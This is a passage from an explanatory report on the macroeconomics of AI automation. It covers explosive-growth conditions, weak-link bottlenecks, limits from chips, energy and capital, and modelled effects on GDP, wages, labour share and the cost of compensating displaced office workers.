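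In the model, new ideas also make people more productive at everything they do, but they don't improve AI or help it take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues set the abilities of AI in advance for each scenario. In the extreme one, AI cuts the cost of the work it does by a factor of about 1.6 in 2026 and 2.2 in 2030, and they write that these numbers can be read as already including any gains from AI improving itself. The 0.61 percent therefore leaves out whatever AI research does for AI. If automated laboratories are why AI becomes so good by 2030, the model counts their effect as cheaper office work, not as innovation. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound.

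In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI does 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030, nine tenths of it without a worker, so fY is about 0.27. If AI did the same share of the work in software, chip and general research, the terms of the explosion condition would add up to about 2, twice the threshold. With βH at 1, the sum would be 0.96, just below the threshold. This comparison is rough because the condition assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks, while their scenario uses 0.5.

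## What could hold growth back

The condition for explosive growth assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that machines can't do become bottlenecks, which Charles Jones calls weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of economic development, named after the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger. Cold made the seals brittle, which caused the shuttle to explode in 1986 regardless of the quality of its other parts.

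### What free work is worth

Take an economy with workers and no machines, where people divide their time evenly among many equally important tasks. AI then begins to do a share s of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, and the workers who used to do them move to the rest. Output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If s is 0.3, each remaining task gets 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many workers. At an elasticity of 0 that is the whole gain, because free work of one kind can't replace any work of another kind. At an elasticity of 0.5, the free work also makes up for part of the shortage elsewhere. This adds a second factor of 1.43, so output roughly doubles.

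| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.66 times | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain in output comes from the last tasks to be automated. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating the first half of the tasks quadruples output, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by 100. An economy could therefore automate most of its work and still show little sign of explosive growth.

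The result also depends on whether workers can move to other tasks. When drafting became free, the firm that drafts and checks reports could at most double its output, because the amount of checking stayed the same. If the people who wrote the drafts become equally good checkers, output quadruples.

### Estimating weak links from past automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how much weak links have mattered since 1950. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Most of the studies they cite find an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.7 between capital and labour. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because the capital-labour figure also reflects firms moving whole tasks from people to machines.

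The share of business income that goes to computers further supports the view that the elasticity of substitution is below 1. That share has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. When the elasticity is below 1, an input's share of income falls as it becomes extremely plentiful.

Nobody keeps statistics on which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list up to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate in which years machines did them. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

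Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official productivity data and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Even so, if machines had never gone beyond the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity since then. A firm that is short of delivery drivers, for example, gains little from faster calculators. Growth came mainly from moving more tasks from people to machines, which improved faster.

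ChatGPT's judgements are the weakest part of this estimate. If tasks had moved to machines at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times as a check.

The next simulations use a model in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern. US growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. For 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines will eventually do everything or 3 percent of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5 percent a year in the second, because output can then grow only as fast as people get better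 at the tasks that still need them.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run trend, so the real economy is already behind it. If the faster improvement began in 2027 instead, the same 40-year path would reach infinite income around 2067.

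Jones and Tonetti's results have changed from draft to draft. In the slow case, people are 19 percent richer by 2060 in the January version and 13 percent richer in the March version. The contrast between the two simulations is more informative than either set of dates.

Charles Jones makes the same argument for a wider audience in his 2026 essay, where he notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In his May 2026 slides, Jones also considers the pessimistic possibility that electricity, engines and semiconductors kept growth from slowing, and that AI will only keep it at 2 percent for a while longer. He thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but that the change will take 30 years rather than five. His example of the delay is self-driving cars, which completed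 a desert race in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

By one essay's estimate, unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, reports a similar calculation for all office work. Even if that work made up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaced all of it, GDP would rise by only 19 percent.

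These estimates are so low partly because they assume nobody changes jobs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that free office work would raise GDP by about 18 percent if it accounts for a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3. If the freed workers moved to the remaining human tasks, did them equally well and so doubled the labour available there, the same production formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double. Retraining takes time, so the true gain would start near the estimate without job changes and rise as people switch occupations. None of these figures includes new ideas from AI research or additional machines.

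*Conversable Economist* concludes that the effects on growth will be modest for a decade or two. This assumes that AI will automate work at about the historical pace, as in the first simulation. In the second simulation, growth reaches nearly 10 percent a year by 2040.

### Automation that outruns the weak links

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, the tasks not yet automated that limit total output. Both groups could accept a low elasticity of substitution between tasks and still disagree about how fast AI will automate the remaining ones. Davidson and colleagues found that growth can explode even with a low elasticity if automation advances fast enough.

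For output to grow by 30 percent a year in a labour-only economy, machines have to take over 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, or 17 percent if it is 0.3. This is seven to ten times the historical rate of 1.7 percent. A constant 12 percent a year produces fast but steady growth. For growth to keep accelerating, the percentage has to keep rising, and there must be enough machines to do all the automated tasks.

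Research can make the percentage rise, because new ideas make machines better and so let them take over more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this feedback is strong enough for an explosion if

(growth in people's productivity at their tasks + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output > 1

where x is the percentage of remaining tasks that machines take over each year at the start. With 0.5 percent for people's productivity, 3 percent for output and an elasticity of 0.3, x has to exceed 1.75 percent. The historical rate is only just below that. Even the slow simulation is on its way to growth of about 19 percent a year in the very long run, although nobody alive today would see it. So weak links do very little in this model to lower the ceiling, as long as machines can eventually do every task. They mainly delay the explosion, by decades.

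The length of the delay depends mainly on physical work. Jones and Tonetti give examples of jobs that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The fastest scenario in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's model has growth of 13 percent. Bayesian Investor also points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect.

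The objection to extrapolating the 1.7 percent is fair, but the evidence for it is weaker, because it extends rapid progress on computer-based tasks to physical ones. *Bayesian Investor* also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. It would still matter if electricity or land became the scarce input, but machines can produce more electricity, whereas they can't quickly produce more skilled adults.

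### Smarter researchers and more of them

Weak links also affect the research meant to remove them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of the field's tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the other tasks limit the field's overall progress. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget moves money to the remaining human tasks as AI gets cheaper.

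The table shows the speed of progress compared with a laboratory where people do everything, calculated using his formula with an elasticity of 0.5 between research tasks. AI's cost advantage is how much more work it does per dollar than a person at the tasks it can do.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | 10 times the work per dollar | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 times as fast | 3.3 times | 4 times |
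| 90% | 6.8 times | 28 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 9.6 times | 84 times | 10,000 times |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, further tenfold improvements soon add very little. Benjamin Jones finds that a 1 percent improvement in AI speeds up research by 1 percent times the share of the budget spent on machines. In the first row, that share is 50 percent when AI costs as much as people for the same work. It falls to 9 percent when AI has a 100-fold cost advantage, so a further 1 percent improvement speeds up research by only 0.09 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this quantity the marginal return to intelligence.

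AI will speed up research much more in some fields than in others. Much of software design happens on a computer, whereas a new cancer drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people. A highly capable AI might choose a better molecule in an afternoon, but the trial results would still take years. If the range of tasks AI can do stays fixed, the remaining tasks limit how fast research can go. Every additional task that AI learns raises that limit, and simulations good enough to replace some of the trials would raise it a lot.

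Research may not speed up without limit even if AI can do all of it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) points out that a second copy of a factory doubles output, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that this is always possible, which implies that technology could advance at any speed with enough researchers.

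Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding an improvement, building it and testing it. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations can't start until others have finished, and a million AI researchers need to know what the others have learned to avoid repeating their work.

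He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology to the usual model, which includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of coordinating them. If coordination improves at least as fast as the research effort grows, the explosion happens when the usual model predicts. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

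Trammell gives no dates, but the simplest equation for explosive growth shows how long poor coordination could delay a singularity. Suppose AI technology is improving by 30 percent a year, and each further 1 percent improvement raises that rate by 0.5 percent. A singularity is then 6.7 years away. If poor coordination reduces the 0.5 to 0.1, the wait becomes 33 years, and at zero the singularity never comes.

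Nobody has measured how much coordination problems would slow research by millions of AIs. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been a bigger problem than difficulty coordinating them, so historical data contain little information about what would happen at that scale. AI should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's complete records, which would give a large one-time gain. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

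Trammell proposes giving growing teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, to see when extra agents stop helping within a fixed time. This would be much cheaper than the trial of chips against researchers that Cunningham and colleagues suggested. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. His argument makes the short timetables less certain but doesn't rule them out, since AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent instead of more numerous.

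### Robots, electricity, chips, money and politics

An economy that automates cognitive work still needs physical inputs. If the supply of an input can't grow, it limits how large output can get. Otherwise, it delays growth until supply catches up. Land is the clearest example of a fixed input. If land accounts for 5 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is 0.5, unlimited amounts of everything else could raise output at most 20-fold. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would take more than 11 years to reach that limit.

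Without capable robots, AI can do only office work, so in Jones and Tonetti's model its direct effect is limited to the one-time gain of 18 to 48 percent. *Bayesian Investor* argues that the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering, and cites the robot-learning systems ALOHA Unleashed and π0 as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. But a robot that shows dexterity in a demonstration is still some way from one that can rewire an old house for less than an electrician charges.

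Even with a perfect robot design, building enough robots would take time. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, factories reach a million robots a month. At that rate, building a billion would take 83 years. If output instead started at a million in the first year and doubled every year, it would take about ten years. Robots that help build robot factories would shorten the delay considerably, so robotics would limit how high growth can go only if machines can never do some essential physical work.

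Electricity limits how many chips can run at once, and *Bayesian Investor* expects energy to be among the main weak links after 2030. If the power available to AI grew by 20 percent a year and each unit of electricity supported 30 percent more computing than the year before, computing power would grow by 56 percent a year. It would double every 19 months, whereas it has doubled every seven months since 2022. This large slowdown would affect AI research as well as AI labour. More power stations and grid connections can be built, though, and the physical limit on energy use is far off. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about 35 years to reach that limit.

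Chip supply could also hold growth back because factories take years to build. If a new factory takes three years and the stock of AI chips keeps doubling every seven months, its owners have to plan for a stock 35 times as large as today's. Few companies would risk their money on that, so production will probably fall behind the trend even if demand doesn't. Memory also limits performance. If a chip spends half its time waiting for data, an infinitely fast processor would only make it twice as fast. Shortages of processors and memory would delay growth until more factories were built, but a physical limit on how good chips can get would reduce how far growth could go.

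The cost of chips could end the present trend before physical limits do. A stock of chips that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, spending has to rise 2.3-fold a year to sustain that growth. Starting from $500 billion, spending would reach about $35 trillion a year after five years, or 70 percent of what all the world's workers earn. Spending could reach that level only if AI had already made the world much richer.

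If investors reach their limit first, spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 2 percent a year and chips kept getting cheaper as fast as before, computing power would double about every 23 months. Limits on investment therefore delay growth most when AI's revenues arrive late. If investors lost confidence and stopped investing for a decade, the economic loop might not start in that time, but this wouldn't change what AI could eventually produce.

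Unlike other constraints on growth, political resistance can be permanent if people choose to make it so. Residents who object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills can block a project, but the developer can usually build elsewhere. Local opposition therefore mostly delays construction, adding to the wait for a grid connection. National limits on data centres would reduce a country's own growth more, but would have less effect on global growth if other countries kept building. Opposition could also grow as AI takes jobs, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

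Charles Jones warns that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive before most of the benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could attack the financial system using AI that is superhuman at software engineering. A disaster of that kind could lead to much stricter controls on AI.

Laws that reserve work for people would directly lower the limit on output. A society might insist on human judges, teachers and nurses even after machines could do those jobs well. In the labour-only economy, reserving 5 percent of tasks for people limits output to 20 times its original level if the elasticity is 0, and to 400 times if it is 0.5. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the reserved tasks, though everyone could be extremely rich by then.

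## How automated office tasks change output, wages and profits

AI could change incomes well before any of these limits matters. If firms automate much of their office work by 2030, the economy will produce more, but office workers may not receive the extra income. Korinek and colleagues designed their model for the Anthropic Institute to calculate the size of the gain under different assumptions, and how workers and owners of capital would share it.

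### The five inputs

Five numbers describe what AI does in each scenario. The first, m, is the share of tasks that AI is useful for, and contract review could be one of them. The second, d, is the share of instances of those tasks that firms do with AI, such as the fraction of contracts they review with it. The third, a, is how much cheaper AI makes each of those instances. The fourth is the share of AI's instances that it handles without a worker, and the fifth is the number of new tasks for people that appear for every task automated.

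| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks where firms use it (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance, as a logarithm (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same gain as a cut in cost | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's instances done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

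The model weights tasks by the wages firms pay for them, so a task that accounts for 2 percent of the national wage bill counts as 2 percent of all tasks.

For mid-2026, the starting value of m comes from data on how people use Claude at work, and the starting gain per instance comes from field trials. About 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, according to Census Bureau surveys, but d starts at 10 percent because those firms used it for few tasks and only some of the time.

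The 2030 values are assumptions, and some are closer to present experience than others. About half of the conversations in Claude's chat app already look like automation, as do about three quarters of the requests that companies send from their own software. The extreme scenario's assumption that the US economy creates no new tasks for people is further from experience. Between 1947 and 1987, the economy created roughly as many new tasks for people as machines took over, and between 1987 and 2017 it created about half as many.

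### From the inputs to GDP

Only three of the five inputs affect productivity:

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is the labour share. AI lowers the cost of work that people used to do, and wages make up 60 percent of the economy's costs. The three scenarios give

- modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0072, or about 0.7 percent
- substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0324, or about 3 percent
- extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, or about 14 percent

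The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large gains, and the full model puts the extreme figure at 13.4 percent.

A contract review that costs 36 percent less saves the same amount whether AI replaces the lawyer or helps, so this calculation is the same in both cases. But the economy needs much more capital if AI replaces the lawyer. A lawyer who works faster with AI still does the review, whereas an AI system that reviews contracts alone needs chips and a data centre. Building this extra capital makes GDP rise by much more than TFP.

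The table compares each scenario in 2030 with the no-AI path, on which the economy grows by 2 percent a year.

| Difference from the no-AI path in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Office wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
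| Total income of workers | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total income of capital owners | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the substantial scenario, the extra capital adds about 5.5 percent to GDP, which is the growth in capital multiplied by capital's share of income. The TFP gain adds 3 percent and higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent, for a total of roughly the 8.3 percent in the table. The extra capital also contributes more than the TFP gain in the extreme scenario.

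The modest scenario amounts to ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, GDP grows by 5.4 percent in the year to 2030, compared with 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

### Why published estimates differ tenfold

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the same kind of multiplication in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and estimated that AI would raise TFP by only 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got 6.8 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the two sets of inputs side by side.

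| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten because three moderate disagreements all push in the same direction and multiply together. No single one explains the gap. If Acemoglu accepted that 60 percent of GDP is exposed and changed nothing else, his estimated gain would still be only 2 percent.

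The first two rows also show how much of the economy's work AI would do. Acemoglu's figures imply 4.6 percent, close to the 4 percent in the modest scenario. Aghion and Bunel's estimate, which counts as optimistic among economists, implies 30 percent, the same as in the extreme scenario. Their TFP gain is half as large as that scenario's because they assume smaller savings on each task. They also spread the gain over ten years instead of six. The definitions don't match exactly, since a task can be profitable to automate before firms have done so.

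Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technological revolutions, which requires none of these inputs. If AI raises productivity as those revolutions did, it should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, more than Aghion and Bunel's version of the formula gives. The comparison could capture new products and industries, which the formula leaves out because it counts only savings on existing work. But it relies on the disputed assumption that AI is comparable to those earlier technologies.

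### Why office wages fall while the average rises

Suppose AI lets a property company design, finance and sell twice as many houses. The company then needs more builders, but the number of builders hasn't changed, so their pay goes up. Pay also rises in all the other jobs that AI doesn't affect, because cheap office work can't easily make up for a shortage of other work. Office workers compete for fewer tasks, and most can't quickly retrain as electricians.

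In the extreme scenario, about 53 percent of the people with jobs in 2030 do office work, down from 62 percent. They earn 11.5 percent less than on the no-AI path, while the other 47 percent earn 33.6 percent more. The weighted average of these changes is a gain of nearly 10 percent, but it excludes people who are out of work and so overstates how well the workforce as a whole does.

Wages can rise and still be below the no-AI path, because wages on that path grow by 1.67 percent a year after inflation. In the substantial scenario, office workers earn 5 or 6 percent more in 2030 than in mid-2026, but in the extreme scenario they earn about 6 percent less.

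The fall in office wages also depends on how quickly employers cut pay. If pay adjusted immediately, office wages would drop to 42 percent below the no-AI path in the extreme scenario, while other wages rose by 70 percent. If pay adjusted very slowly, office workers who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but many more would lose their jobs.

The 33.6 percent gain for other workers is probably too high. The model has no robots that could do their jobs, and it assigns a single wage to each group, so an accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full pay from the first day. In studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, and the losses are concentrated among those who change occupation.

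### Why the labour share falls by a quarter

Automation moves the whole payment for a task from the worker to the owner of the machine, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. In the extreme scenario, AI does 27 percent of all work without a worker. Wages for that work used to equal 16 percent of GDP. AI does each task for 45 percent of the old cost, but firms use more of this work because it is cheaper, so its share of total spending falls only to about 11 percent. Those 11 percentage points now go to capital, which lowers the labour share from 60 to 49 percent.

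The remaining four points, from 49 to 45 percent, come from a higher price of capital. When firms everywhere want more machines, the owners can charge more for them, and the yearly return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent.

Even in the substantial scenario, the labour share falls four points to 56 percent in about four years, only slightly less than it fell over the four decades after 1980. The 60 percent starting point is a conventional figure. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reported that the measured US share had already reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Using 0.53 instead of 0.6 in the TFP formula would make every gain about an eighth smaller.

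### How the supply of capital decides the split

Whatever AI adds to productivity has to go to somebody, as either higher wages or a higher price for the use of capital:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of capital ≈ TFP gain

In the substantial scenario, the average wage is almost 2 percent higher. TFP rises by 2.9 percent, but the price of capital also rises, by about 4.5 percent. Because capital's share of income is 0.4, that increase takes up 1.8 points of the TFP gain and leaves 1.1 points for wages. If investors could build machines as fast as firms want them, the price of capital would not rise and workers would get the whole gain, as most economic models predict for the long run. Wages would then be about 5.5 percent higher.

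The result therefore depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its price rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 3 and test other values.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, extreme scenario | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
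| Average wage, substantial scenario | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Return on capital, extreme scenario | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour share, extreme scenario | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

At an elasticity of 1, the average worker is worse off in both scenarios than without AI, although GDP is 6 percent higher in one and 21 percent higher in the other.

An elasticity of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest. Korinek and colleagues justify it by arguing that investors worldwide can finance computing power and that companies can build it in a year or two. But the capital stock on the no-AI path is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so making it 56 percent larger takes extra capital worth almost two years of GDP, nearly all of it after 2027. That looks implausible even with foreign money. If AI did improve that fast, either firms would have to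 use less of it than the scenario assumes, or wages would be closer to those in the column for an elasticity of 1.

Weak AI can be worse for wages than powerful AI. With the substantial scenario's inputs, the model's approximate formula gives a higher average wage if the elasticity is above about 1.3. If automating each task saved only a third as much (a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.45), the elasticity would have to be above 5.5 for the average wage to rise, so at the assumed value of 3 the wage would fall. Workers would lose just as many tasks, but output would rise much less, so there would be less new demand for the work they did next. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

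### What it would take to compensate office workers

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45 percent of GDP instead of 60 percent, but GDP is 32 percent larger. Office workers lose 31 percent of their combined pay, and other workers together gain nearly the same amount. The whole increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital.

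Owners can't spend all of that as profit, because some of it must replace capital that wears out. At the model's depreciation rate of 5 percent a year, replacement uses up about 30 percent of the extra GDP. AI chips lose value much faster. On the other hand, the model assumes perfect competition, so no AI company can charge more than its costs. If a few companies could, owners would take a larger share.

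Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore office workers' income to the no-AI path. Without AI, office workers earn about 37 of every 100 dollars of GDP. With AI, GDP is 132 dollars instead and they earn about 26, so making up the difference takes a little over 11 dollars. After the transfer, everyone else would still have 95 dollars, compared with 63 without AI.

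The gain doesn't always cover the loss so easily. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption: 90 percent of AI's work done without a worker, no new tasks and long job searches. They also set the elasticity of capital supply to 1. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, but compensating office workers would take 84 percent of the increase. A government would have to raise that money through taxes, and past experience suggests it wouldn't. Korinek and colleagues point out that the American regions hit by Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

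### When machines can do every task

The Anthropic Institute's model stops in 2030, while *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages up to full automation. It assumes that tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and that machines can do harder tasks every year.

Automation raises wages at first, because workers move to the remaining tasks, where labor is scarce. But displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until labor is no scarcer than machines. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine's owner receives for the same work.

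The table shows this for an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, calculated with Korinek and Suh's formula. Each machine does as much as one worker at the tasks it can do. A wage of 1 is what people would earn without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 8 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 1 | 2.8 |
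| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With four machines per worker, wages peak when machines can do about 55 percent of the tasks. At 70 percent, doubling the number of machines nearly doubles the wage. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in new machines keeps pace with automation, which eventually lowers wages. Once machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer helps workers.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios that differ in how quickly machines take over tasks. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages keep rising roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth reaches 18 percent a year. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over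 much of the work, but some difficult tasks remain for a long time. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes these simulations and points out that automating too fast can lower wages even if machines never learn to do everything.

With the same assumptions, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimated that the historical rate of automation is 1.7 percent. The limit is so high because the capital stock in this model can eventually grow by 18 percent a year. In a real economy that added machines more slowly, automation would start to hurt wages at a lower rate.

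Natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. If land and minerals receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow, because the fixed supply of resources makes each additional machine less worthwhile. This result assumes that technology doesn't improve in any other way. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research as well, wages benefit along with the rest of the economy. Wages can also keep rising if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge.

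In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages at the same end point. The paper assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. AI then takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food. It may never take over work that the economy can grow without, such as hospitality or live performance, because the chips are worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility", and the boundary depends on what people will want.

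Under these assumptions, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If an AI accountant needs chips that could otherwise produce $80,000 of output a year, a human accountant can't earn more than that, whether GDP doubles or rises a hundredfold. Wages stagnate while output grows at least as fast as computing power. If the economy has nine times the computing power needed to replace every worker, the labour share is at most 10 percent, and with 99 times, at most 1 percent.

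Restrepo also shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they did before and earn their old wages. As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if AI companies can outbid the zone for land or energy it needs, though AI should also help expand the energy supply. The guarantee is also limited because the economy before AI in this model has people but no machines. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model get the same guarantee. After the collapse they earn 1, which is what they would earn without machines, but today's workers have machines and earn much more.

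The path to full automation depends on whether chips or algorithms are scarcer. If chips are scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing power. Pay in a given occupation may fall for a while, but total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and the only limit is what AI can do, firms automate each task as soon as AI learns it. An occupation's wages can then drop suddenly, while people whose work AI can't yet do earn large premiums until it can. The present shortage of chips makes gradual automation more likely, though a rapid advance in efficiency could change that.

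Once most income goes to the owners of computing power, people's living standards depend mainly on what they own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares inequality in income and property using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and transfers, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The paper concludes that under full automation, only policies that reach capital income, such as giving everyone a stake in the capital or paying a basic income out of taxes on it, can lastingly reduce inequality. Such policies would be harder for a country whose AI belongs mostly to foreign companies, because much of the income would go abroad.

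## From lost tasks to unemployment and weak demand

When firms need less office work, office workers can lose pay, lose their jobs, or both. In the model that Korinek and colleagues built for the Anthropic Institute, the mix of pay cuts and job losses depends on how quickly office pay falls and how easily people can move to other occupations.

### How lost tasks become layoffs

After AI takes over some tasks, firms would still employ every office worker if pay fell to a low enough level, but it falls towards that level slowly. All three scenarios set wage rigidity at 0.5, which means that half of the gap between actual pay and that level remains after a year. Meanwhile, firms have more office workers than they want at the current wage. They stop replacing people who quit and, if that isn't enough, lay off the rest of the surplus.

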